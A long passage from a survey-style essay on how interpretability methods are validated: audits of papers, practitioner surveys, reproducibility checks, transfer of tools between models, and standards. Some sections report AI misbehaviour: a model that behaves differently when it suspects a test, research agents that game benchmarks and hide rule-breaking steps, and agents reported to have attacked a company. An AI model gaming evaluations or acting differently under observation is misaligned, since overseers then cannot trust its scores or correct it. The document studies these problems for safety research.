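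The two communities also repeated each other's debates. By 2018 language researchers had noticed that many probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so they added baselines and limited how complex a probe could be. Heap and colleagues still had to run a similar check on SAEs in 2025. Language researchers had also linked single neurons to sentiment or syntax, then faced the objection that one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Many people adopted SAEs to solve that problem, but SAEs need the same demanding causal tests as the neuron studies did.

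This looks like the cycle that Shwed and Bearman saw in early smoking research, but here the cause was that newcomers hadn't read what the people who worked on probes had learned. A citation network from those years would probably have shown two separate groups, but it would have been wrong to infer that they disagreed. This supports Bruggeman and his co-authors on that point.

Poor communication probably brought little of the benefit it has in Zollman's models, since much of the work was on similar methods. The repetition had some value, because a fault is more believable when two groups find it independently, but the second group could have known about it years earlier.

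Saphra and Wiegreffe see signs that language researchers and the newer mechanistic interpretability community are converging. Language researchers speak at mechanistic interpretability meetings, and the newer community submits more papers to general machine-learning conferences, though not to specialised language venues. Many language researchers now call their own work mechanistic, but the label attracts students and grants, so its spread is weak evidence that the two groups agree on which methods are valid.

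The account comes largely from one side, since both authors had published in the language community. However, they discussed the paper with Olah and with Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the other community. Some of their evidence consists of social media posts.

### What papers claim to contain

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. On average, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability, 11% included a user study, and 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model.

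The results for each conference make it possible to compare one year with the next.

| Share of papers that claimed to | NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | ICML, 2023 to 2024 | ICLR, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on mechanistic interpretability | 18% to 23% | 8% to 17% | 20% to 30% |
| Propose a new method | 75% to 80% | 76% to 75% | 75% to 80% |
| Give a formal definition | 7% to 7% | 16% to 10% | 14% to 11% |
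| Test faithfulness | 49% to 52% | 58% to 53% | 63% to 61% |
| Include a user study | 11% to 11% | 11% to 9% | 11% to 11% |

Mechanistic interpretability grew at all three conferences, but definitions, faithfulness tests and user studies did not consistently become more common. One might expect them to if the field were settling on shared ways to check its methods. However, these changes span only one year, and some could be chance.

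The figures also depend on how accurately the language model read the papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them, or 88%. Because the sample was small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. This uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion that most papers propose new methods, but it matters more for rare features such as user studies. If the model got 12% of its answers wrong, whatever the question, it would report a user study in 12% of papers even if none had one. Its errors are probably not spread so evenly, but the evidence better supports saying that few papers include a user study than saying that 11% do.

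About half of the papers were mainly about models designed to be interpretable from the start, such as those with a simple explicit rule for each decision. Only about a quarter were mainly about explaining otherwise opaque models. Faithfulness is less of a problem when the explanation is the model itself, so the averages mix two kinds of research with different needs. There is also no comparison with other topics, and 77% may not be unusual because machine-learning conferences favour new methods in general.

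Results were similar for 2025 papers at two more specialised conferences. New methods were the main contribution in 77% of the explainability papers at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and 66% at ACL, a language conference. User studies were more common there, at about 20%, but formal definitions appeared in none of the CVPR papers and about 4% of the ACL ones.

A review of 18,254 explainability papers from MIT Lincoln Laboratory found a much lower rate of human testing: 0.7% included tests of their claims on people. That is about 128 papers, compared with about 68 (11% of 617) in the other review. The percentages differ mainly because one total is 30 times the other, so they are meaningful only together with the rule for deciding which papers count. Both reviews nevertheless found that such tests are rare.

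A lack of user studies is more serious for some claims than for others. A company that says an explanation helps doctors make better decisions has to test that claim with doctors. But if a researcher says that a circuit carries out addition, people's reactions to the circuit are irrelevant, and intervening on the model would give better evidence.

### How people choose a method and check it

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used explainability methods and asked each about a recent project. Their main results cover 34 people, most of them academics. Respondents could give more than one answer.

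| Answer | People out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Chose the method because it was easy to use or well documented | 18 |
| Chose it because it was popular | 16 |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 10 |
| Checked explanations against expert knowledge | 15 |
| Used sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 |
| Used a quantitative measure | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did not check whether explanations were correct | 8 |

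If the coordination models are right, popularity should matter, and this is some of the only direct evidence that people choose explanation methods partly because others do. But a popular method may also have better software, or people may assume it is popular because it works.

The most common check, comparing an explanation with expert knowledge, is open to the experimenter's regress. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. A doctor would reject a faithful saliency map, which would highlight the label, but accept an unfaithful one that highlighted the lungs. Agreement with an expert is good evidence about the explanation only if the model reasons as the expert does, and whether it does is what the user wants to find out. Five of the eight people who did no checks assumed their explanations were correct because the explanations matched their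 expectations.

The respondents also had not converged on particular tools. Twenty-four people used feature attribution, the most popular family of methods, but they named 16 different techniques. Some of this variety may be reasonable, since they worked on different problems. Still, 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight did not know which method to choose.

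Even so, most were satisfied. Fifteen said the method had helped significantly, and 11 said it had helped moderately. The researchers point out that people with good experiences may have been more willing to take part, and earlier work found that users can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

Only four of the 34 respondents had used mechanistic interpretability, so the survey mostly covers people who apply older methods and can't show what researchers who study circuits or SAEs think of their own tools. With so few respondents, even the main figures are rough. If 10 of 34 people in a random sample chose a method for its research support, the true share could easily be between 15% and 45%, and there is no reason to treat these volunteers as a random sample.

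### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Lin and Liu examined whether mechanistic interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, an activation patching study may conclude that a circuit produces a behaviour. This conclusion holds only if the circuit includes every important pathway, patching does not switch on a normally inactive pathway, and the score captures the behaviour of interest. Economists call such conditions identification assumptions, and usually state them when they claim to have measured a causal effect.

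In a first audit, one person coded ten papers on circuits, SAEs, probes and related methods. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some. Five used a validation score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three more did so with some caveats. The other two clearly distinguished them, and both were written mainly to criticise existing methods.

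Lin and Liu chose these ten papers deliberately, so the results can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. They then had two people independently code 30 papers, and the coders again found none with a dedicated section. But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. An abstract is unlikely to show whether the main text has such a section, so this second result adds little to the first.

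The coders also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 57%. Some of that would happen by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the coders agreed 57% of the time, and κ was 0.26. These figures imply that they would have agreed about 42% of the time by chance, and that their actual agreement was only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score in place of an assumption, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved.

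Lin and Liu think the low agreement strengthens their case, because papers that state their assumptions clearly would be easier to code. That may be true of full papers, but it is less convincing for abstracts, which have little room to state assumptions.

Under the stricter count, all six SAE papers used a validation score in place of an assumption, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that earlier work on how patching can mislead made researchers who use it more careful. If so, criticism changes practice in this field. But 13 abstracts are weak evidence for this, and some of the patching papers may themselves be the critiques.

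### Running the experiments again

Papers can also describe experiments inaccurately, and readers who rely on the text may agree about a result that the code does not produce. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an automated reviewer that reads the text, runs the code, tries to repeat the results and tests whether they hold in new settings. They applied it to 30 pieces of mechanistic interpretability research, ten written by people and 20 produced by an AI research agent. Half of the agent's pieces were replications of published work, and half were attempts at open questions.

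More than 90% failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one check of whether the conclusions fitted the evidence. One AI-generated replication reported strong support for a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's. Another reported a correlation of 0.66, but a rerun gave 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, a limit that was not disclosed. Among the human projects, one lacked the code for two of its reported analyses, and another included a file that would not open.

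Human reviewers used the same checklist. They found 87 problems, of which the automated reviewer found 67. It also reported 51 that they had missed. If all of these were real and the two had searched independently, one could estimate the total number of problems as

87 × (67 + 51) / 67 ≈ 153

Together they found 138 problems, so about 15 would remain undetected. The true number remaining is probably higher, because both are likely to find the obvious problems and miss the subtle ones.

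The human reviewers who missed the 51 failures were three of the paper's own authors, not a journal's referees, and only one of them examined each project. The team ran the automated reviewer three times and counted a failure if any run reported one, which raises the number. The automated reviewer also sometimes flagged style issues, such as repeated code, but the human reviewers rated its judgments above 4.7 out of 5 on average.

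The automated reviewer agreed with the human reviewers more than 80% of the time when it had full access, but only about 45% of the time on average when it could not run the code or could see only the final report. This is a reason to doubt how much ordinary readers of interpretability papers can detect. The result is weaker evidence about the quality of human research, because an AI agent produced two-thirds of the sample.

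### From published papers to beliefs

Paper counts show what researchers work on more reliably than what they believe, because someone who stops believing in a method usually stops writing about it and leaves no record of the change. The Google DeepMind team was unusual in publicly announcing that it would give sparse autoencoder (SAE) research a lower priority.

Suppose 40 of 100 researchers think a method is valid, and each publishes two papers a year that use it. The other 60 doubt the method, but only six of them publish a critique that year. Of the 86 papers that use or criticise the method, 80 (93%) will seem to support it, even though most of the researchers doubt it.

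This evidence can also lead readers to overestimate disagreement. Researchers may propose a new SAE because they accept the general approach and want to improve it, so a high proportion of papers with new methods doesn't necessarily show disagreement. People may also understand one another well enough in practice without formal definitions, though the four meanings of "mechanistic" suggest that they often don't.

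Asking researchers is more direct if the questions are specific. If asked "Do SAEs work?", they may answer about different uses. A survey could instead ask how likely they think a particular kind of SAE is to recover a particular planted mechanism, before anyone runs the test. The prediction markets in the 70-team brain-imaging study worked similarly. Repeating the question after the result would show whether the test changed anyone's mind, and asking the same people a year later which methods they were using would show whether it changed their practice.

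## How far validation runs behind AI capability

A common worry is that researchers will agree on interpretability methods too late to check the models those methods were meant for. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen as models grow. Researchers' beliefs are hard to observe, but the dates when they first tested a method are on record and can help assess this worry.

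### When three methods got their first tests

| Method | Introduced | First widely cited null test or control | First shared benchmark for comparing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2014 | 2018 | 2019 |
| Probes | 2015 or 2016 | 2018 or 2019 | 2024 |
| Sparse autoencoders on language models | 2023 | 2023 on a one-layer model, 2025 on larger ones | 2025 |

Several of these dates are judgment calls. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probes to a series of papers that began in 2015, while *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) credits linear probes to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. Language researchers were comparing probes on trained and random networks by 2018. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which give each word an arbitrary label and check whether a probe can learn those labels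 too.

The benchmark dates depend on what a benchmark is meant to compare. The ten shared probing tasks that Alexis Conneau and colleagues published in 2018 compared language models rather than probing methods. The 2024 date is for CausalGym, which compares probes with other methods by changing the model along the direction each method finds. For saliency maps, the 2019 benchmark by Sara Hooker and colleagues measures how much accuracy falls when the network is retrained without the pixels that a map ranks highest.

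The wait for a null test fell from four years for saliency maps to at most two for SAEs. The field may have become quicker to check its methods, but three famous methods are a small sample, and many more people were working on interpretability by 2023.

A null test does not establish agreement either. Researchers still dispute what these methods show, so the time from introduction to agreement will be at least 12 years for saliency maps, ten for probes and three for SAEs. Shared benchmarks have not ended the disputes. Korznikov and colleagues published their random baselines for SAEs the year after the first SAE benchmark appeared.

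### A capability series measured in hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 61-fold increase in 29 months. In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

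METR's January figures imply that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, though later estimates by others put the doubling time closer to four months. At the slower rate, the horizon would have grown 64-fold in the two years between the introduction of SAEs and their first shared benchmark.

The horizon is a length of task, while the delay in the table is the time between two publications, so we can't conclude that validation fell behind by a factor of 64. A model's horizon can double without its internal workings becoming twice as hard to explain, and a successful null test doesn't correspond to explaining any particular number of hours of work.

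The age of the models researchers test would be a better measure of the lag. The largest models tested in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) were Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, both released in 2024, so the results apply to models about two years old. Kramár's team, at Google DeepMind, could test probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, in a paper dated January 2026.

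Outside researchers usually have to wait for a developer to publish a model's parameters. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out that safety concerns about the most powerful models motivate much interpretability research, yet researchers often can't access those models. Two studies are too few to show how the lag has changed over time, but someone could track it by recording the age of the most capable model in each validation test. The more findings about old models hold for new ones, the less a two-year lag matters.

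### Why the lag might be permanent

The argument that validation will always trail capability has three premises:

1. Validating a method takes a roughly fixed time.
2. A new model can undo a validation.
3. Capability grows without waiting.

If all three are true, researchers will finish validating a method for one generation of models when developers have already moved on to another.

A simple calculation shows how much each premise matters. Suppose validation takes V months, a new generation of models arrives every G months, and a validation has a probability q of surviving each change of generation. By the time researchers finish, V/G generations have passed, so the chance that their result applies to the newest model is

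q^(V/G)

With a new generation every four months, the results are as follows.

| Chance of surviving each generation (q) | Validation takes 24 months | Validation takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 35% |
| 90% | 53% | 85% |
| 98% | 89% | 97% |

The numbers are invented, and real failures may not be independent, since one change of architecture could undo many results at once. But the example shows that a long delay does little harm if results carry over reliably. q has to be low for validation never to catch up.

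### Incentives and the missing signal of success

The time validation takes has varied widely in the past. The dispute over forensic DNA lasted about seven years, and the one over the ohm lasted at least fifty. Once someone has built a set of planted mechanisms or a null test, researchers can reuse it to test the next method much faster.

Orgad and colleagues attribute part of the delay to incentives. Journals and conferences accept interpretability papers that present a new method without showing that it is useful, and reviewers may dismiss practical demonstrations as mere engineering. Interpretability also lacks the clear signal of success that benchmark scores give elsewhere in machine learning.

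Their remedy is to judge interpretability by whether it is actionable, meaning that its findings lead people to do something outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have done. They rate a proposed action by its concreteness, or how exactly the researchers specify it, and by how well the researchers have tested that it works. A method for correcting one fact inside a model, with measurements of the result, scores high on both, while a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low.

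One study found that other researchers do cite interpretability papers, but mostly for their ideas, and seldom credit them with a change to how a model is trained, built or evaluated. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable. Researchers who submitted there had chosen a workshop on this subject, so the rate in the wider field may be higher.

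Actionable findings would give researchers quicker feedback, and Orgad and colleagues argue that successfully applying a finding is evidence that it reflects the model's real behaviour. That evidence is limited, because rival theories about where a model stores facts might lead researchers to the same successful edit.

Their paper shares authors with other papers that call for better evaluation, so these calls are not independent. Fazl Barez, Mor Geva and Naomi Saphra also co-wrote the Barez et al. survey, and Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote the account of the field's two communities.

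### Carrying a tool from one model to another

Armstrong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether findings from one model hold in another. They tried to transfer interpretability tools between every pair of 11 language models, which came from five families and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. One tool was a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests too.

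To carry the direction over, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They then passed the old model's direction through the map and compared its effect with that of the new model's own direction:

recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of own tool − effect of no tool)

If a model normally refuses no harmless requests, but refuses 80% of them with its own direction added and 43% with the carried direction, recovery is 43/80, or about 54%. The researchers ran the same test with a direction that picks out correct answers in two sets of multiple-choice questions, ARC and TruthfulQA.

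| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correct answers, ARC | Correct answers, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts of the kind the tool works on | 102% | 88% | 98% |

A negative figure means the carried tool did worse than no tool. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise recovery to 102%, while random directions recovered at most 1%. Model size hardly mattered, as a direction from a 1-billion-parameter model steered a 70-billion-parameter model with 101% of the effect of the larger model's own direction.

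The ARC figure for ordinary questions was low even though those prompts included 600 ARC questions. The prompts did not include candidate answers, and the tool reads a question together with an answer. Armstrong and colleagues use this idea to derive a coverage score, which estimates, without labels, how much of a tool lies in the part of activation space that the map's prompts reached. Across more than 16,000 runs, recovery rose and fell with the score, so an auditor could use a low score as a sign that a tool will not carry over.

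These results are evidence that researchers don't have to start over with every new model. But transferring a tool to a new model doesn't prove that anyone understood the tool correctly. If a sentiment probe really tracks exclamation marks in the old model, it may track them just as well in the new one. The 11 models are also fairly similar. All are transformers from 2023 or 2024, and none was trained to reason at length before answering.

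### Where findings stop carrying over

Circuits also seem to survive some changes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed the circuit that lets a model complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. Individual components changed as training continued, sometimes late in the process, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. Larger models used more components. A researcher could therefore reuse a description of the algorithm but might have to find the components again.

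*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) concludes more cautiously that findings about how models process their input should generalise, but that findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. It compares models with centred kernel alignment, a score that is close to 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in similar ways. The score was 0.875 before the layers where the models settled on an answer and 0.274 after them. The paper bases its prediction on overall similarity, whereas Armstrong and colleagues tested working tools. Both results could be right, because a useful direction in one model can have a counterpart in another that otherwise organises information differently.

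Further training changes some layers more than others. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained SAEs on a diffusion language model, which fills in many words at once and refines them, then inserted them into a version trained to follow instructions. The SAEs worked almost as well as ones trained on that version, except at the deepest of the six layers tested. SAEs transfer less well when the model has changed more. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), an SAE fitted to the output layer of a finished model failed on copies saved early in its training.

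A new architecture can undermine an existing interpretability method. Many recent models contain mixture-of-experts layers, in which a router sends each activation to a few of many small networks, called experts. Barez and colleagues explain that patching an activation in such a model can change which experts later layers select. The result then mixes the effect of the patched information with the effect of the different route.

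A validation result can stop holding even when the model hasn't changed. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. This can happen when a probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. Suppose each harmful word scores 5, each harmless word scores −1, and a positive average counts as an attack. Ten harmful words in a prompt of 12 words give an average of 4. The same ten in a prompt of 10,000 words give about −1, so the probe misses the attack. The team's new designs helped by taking the highest score instead of the average, but good results also required varied training data. Developers keep extending the length of text their models can read, so this kind of failure arises as models become more capable.

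Developers could also design models that stay interpretable as they grow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in module for concepts, trained across a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. All four measures of interpretability improved with scale. Trends from the small models closely forecast the prediction error of a model with 8 billion parameters, but gave only loose bounds on its interpretability scores. This approach doesn't help with the conventional models that companies deploy now.

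The probability q therefore varies. It seems high for simple directions in similar models and may be low for explanations of late-layer reasoning. Nobody has measured it for circuits in the largest commercial models, partly because finding those circuits takes so much computing. Barez and colleagues note that one type of dictionary used to trace circuits can take thousands of hours on specialised chips for a model with 9 billion parameters.

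### Amodei's race

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known version of the lag argument in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that "we are thus in a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability will become an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models. But he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the diagnostic tool would arrive three to nine years after the systems it is meant to diagnose.

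Anthropic had the more ambitious goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The two forecasts are compatible if detecting most problems is an easier standard than a full diagnosis, but the essay defines neither standard precisely enough for an outsider to tell when Anthropic has met it. Neither forecast includes the time other laboratories would need to check the tool and come to rely on it.

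The number of features found in a model is a poor measure of progress because it depends on the dictionary size that researchers choose. Amodei cites the more than 30 million features that Anthropic had found in Claude 3 Sonnet as evidence of progress. He guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the share found at 3% or less.

Amodei thinks the outcome of the race can be changed. He wants more researchers to work on interpretability, and he argues that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, some of which they could use to make interpretability more reliable. This implies that developers can delay work on capability. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The pause shows that developers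 can wait, at least briefly, but it followed a security incident and was short compared with any delay in the table of methods.

### What official standards ask of an explanation

Standards bodies have published principles before researchers have reached agreement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) after a public workshop and a comment period. The principles are that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that its intended users should understand these explanations, that the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced the outputs, and that the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for.

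The third of these, explanation accuracy, comes closer than anything else in these documents to requiring faithfulness. Phillips and colleagues distinguish it from decision accuracy, since a system can correctly reject a loan application and still give a false reason. They note that researchers have established measures of decision accuracy but are still developing measures of explanation accuracy. The principles also allow simple explanations that omit detail, because an expert and a customer need different explanations. The principles are voluntary, and they define a goal without specifying how to measure it or what score would pass.

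International standards bodies took four more years. ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, a technical specification on the explainability and interpretability of AI systems, on 5 September 2025. ISO/IEC says it covers approaches and methods that can help meet different groups' explainability objectives, with guidance on when each applies. Judging by that scope, the specification helps readers choose methods but doesn't set a test that a method has to pass.

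Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Both articles are binding, but neither mentions circuits or activations, or specifies how to check that an explanation is faithful.

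Technical standards were meant to supply the detail. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, including one on transparency and information for users, by April 2025. The bodies missed the deadline, and the Commission cited the lack of standards as a reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems. The duties had been due to apply in August 2026 for one group of systems and August 2027 for another. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

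| Document | Date | What it asks of an explanation | Test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's four principles | September 2021 | It should be understandable and reflect the system's actual process | None fixed |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | September 2025 | Nothing specific in its stated scope, which is to guide the choice of methods | None in its stated scope |
| EU AI Act | 2024, with high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Users can interpret the output, and some affected people can ask for reasons | None |

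The European delay shows that missing standards can delay rules while companies keep releasing systems. The case is weak evidence that scientific disagreement about interpretability causes such delays. The missing standards covered many other subjects, such as risk management and cybersecurity, and committees of competing firms can be slow even when the science is settled.

### Findings used before there is agreement

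Developers already use interpretability in decisions about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it published a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks. In it, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested. This could make safety tests misleading, because a model might behave well only when it suspects a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations connected with this recognition, suppressed them and ran tests again. In some cases the model then behaved worse.

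Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of activations in a safety audit of Claude as an example of concrete, tested work. The claim that losing test awareness changed the model's behaviour still depends on assuming that suppressing a direction affects behaviour only by reducing that awareness. Suppression may also disturb something else that keeps the behaviour in check, and this could explain part of the change.

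An imperfect method can be useful in this role because it produces a lead. If researchers find a suspicious representation, they can follow it up with other tests, and a false alarm costs them some time. A clean result is different, because people may act on it by releasing the model. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations. Suppose the team had thought there was a 20% chance that such a circuit existed, that it was equally likely to be anywhere, and that the method never misses one in the part it examines. The clean result lowers the chance only to

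(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

Barez and colleagues therefore want reports to say how much of the model the team examined and with what tools.

Kramár and colleagues validated probes in Google's Gemini for a narrow use, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They say their findings informed the probes that Google now uses for this purpose. They could measure errors directly because they had labelled examples of attacks and harmless requests. The best probes performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When a probe passed only uncertain cases to the language model, fewer than 10% of the total, the two together missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

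Google needed a detector with a known error rate on the kinds of request it expected, which did not require other laboratories to agree on what the probes represent. That error rate does not apply to people who deliberately try to evade the detector, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

### Could AI systems do the validation?

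Validation might take much less time if AI systems can do research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested automated researchers on a related problem. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing training methods, trying them and seeing the scores.

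The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean is 0 if any share is 0, so an agent could not succeed by fixing one benchmark and ignoring another.

On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. On the seven problems where experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the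 agents' score is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the highest score would be expected to be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

Chen and colleagues chose these problems because benchmarks for them already existed. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks and agents search for methods that do well on them. In interpretability, the human part is the main difficulty, because researchers do not agree on what a good score would be. Automation already helps where a score exists. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and improves programs, to search for new probe designs, and it found one that did better than the standard ones. Agents could similarly run null tests on every new SAE, or build planted mechanisms in many ways.

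AI agents that search for interpretability methods would also look for shortcuts. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 agent runs and excluded the 2.4% (about 38) in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Interpretability agents could exploit a benchmark of planted mechanisms in the same ways.

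Even honest AI agents could make mistakes that people fail to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is unreliable. Automated research on these tasks could look convincing but contain serious errors, leaving people confident in an unsafe model. This problem applies to interpretability because a wrong explanation can still look plausible.

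Reliable automation would reduce the lag only if it sped up validation more than it sped up model development. In the earlier calculation, with q at 90%, cutting validation from 24 months to 6 raises the chance that a result applies to the newest model from 53% to 85%. But if AI also shortened the time between model generations from four months to one, six generations would again pass during validation, and the chance would return to 53%.

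## Competing proposals for shared rules and the case against fixing them now

Researchers can't speed up validation, with or without AI agents, until they decide what it should consist of. Five recent proposals differ on this. One group wants methods to prove useful on real tasks, and another wants claims to meet general scientific criteria. Others want researchers to state their assumptions, define their objectives first, or submit their work to continuous public review. Fazl Barez co-authored three of the five main papers, so the proposals reflect different priorities more than rival camps.

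### Usefulness on a real task

Neel Nanda and colleagues called in 2025 for a "pragmatic" approach to interpretability. As Orgad and colleagues describe it, researchers would work on specific problems rather than only reverse-engineer models. They would measure progress quickly with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the final goal. Orgad and colleagues' own standard of actionability similarly judges a method by whether it does better than simpler tools at something people need.

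They complain that researchers often compare interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests, one SAE method raises this to 75%, and another raises it to 80%. If the best simple alternative, adding a sentence to the prompt, raises it to 85%, then the better SAE method is 5 percentage points worse than that alternative.

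The main objection is that a tool can succeed for the wrong reason. Adding a large vector to a model's activations might increase refusals because it damages the model's ability to follow any request. Orgad and colleagues therefore ask that an intervention not only succeed on the task but also leave unrelated abilities intact on standard benchmarks and still work with other inputs, random starting points and models. It should also have the effect that the explanation predicts. For instance, someone who claims to have found the component that compares items when a model sorts a list should be able to make the model swap two chosen items.

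These extra tests would expose the damaged model, but the last one needs a task with well-defined steps, such as sorting, and few safety problems have such steps. Using these tests also means that validation no longer rests on usefulness alone. Lan and colleagues add that somebody still has to define success, because a claim that steering "works" depends on a benchmark that may not resemble real use.

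How much the reason matters depends on the purpose. Google could use its cyberattack probes once it had measured their error rate on the requests it expected. But an auditor who says that a model has no deceptive goals is making a claim about the reason itself.

Orgad and colleagues also answer objections to the goal. David Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues agree that exploratory work is necessary and ask only that the field track what its findings allow people to do. Others think safety is the only proper goal, since better performance can also serve harmful ends, but Orgad and colleagues would count both safety and performance. Some practitioners doubt that the standard is achievable, and Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research still lack decisive evidence that they beat the alternatives.

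### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Isabelle Lee and colleagues set out three criteria for interpretability claims in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. A claim is falsifiable if some test could show it to be wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism across repeated runs and small changes in the input. It is predictive if it implies what the model will do in untested conditions.

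Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and chooses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. The neuron might represent "this person is a doctor", which would mean the model infers gender from the job. Or it might represent "this person is male", which would not be a bias. Both readings fit all data like the training data, however often researchers repeat the test. A sentence about a doctor who is clearly a woman can distinguish them, because the neuron should be active if it represents "doctor" and inactive if it represents "male".

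Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models must base their decisions on concepts that experts have named, such as signs of arthritis in an X-ray. The attention row covers explanations that show which words a model's attention heads draw on. The table leaves out circuits and activation patching.

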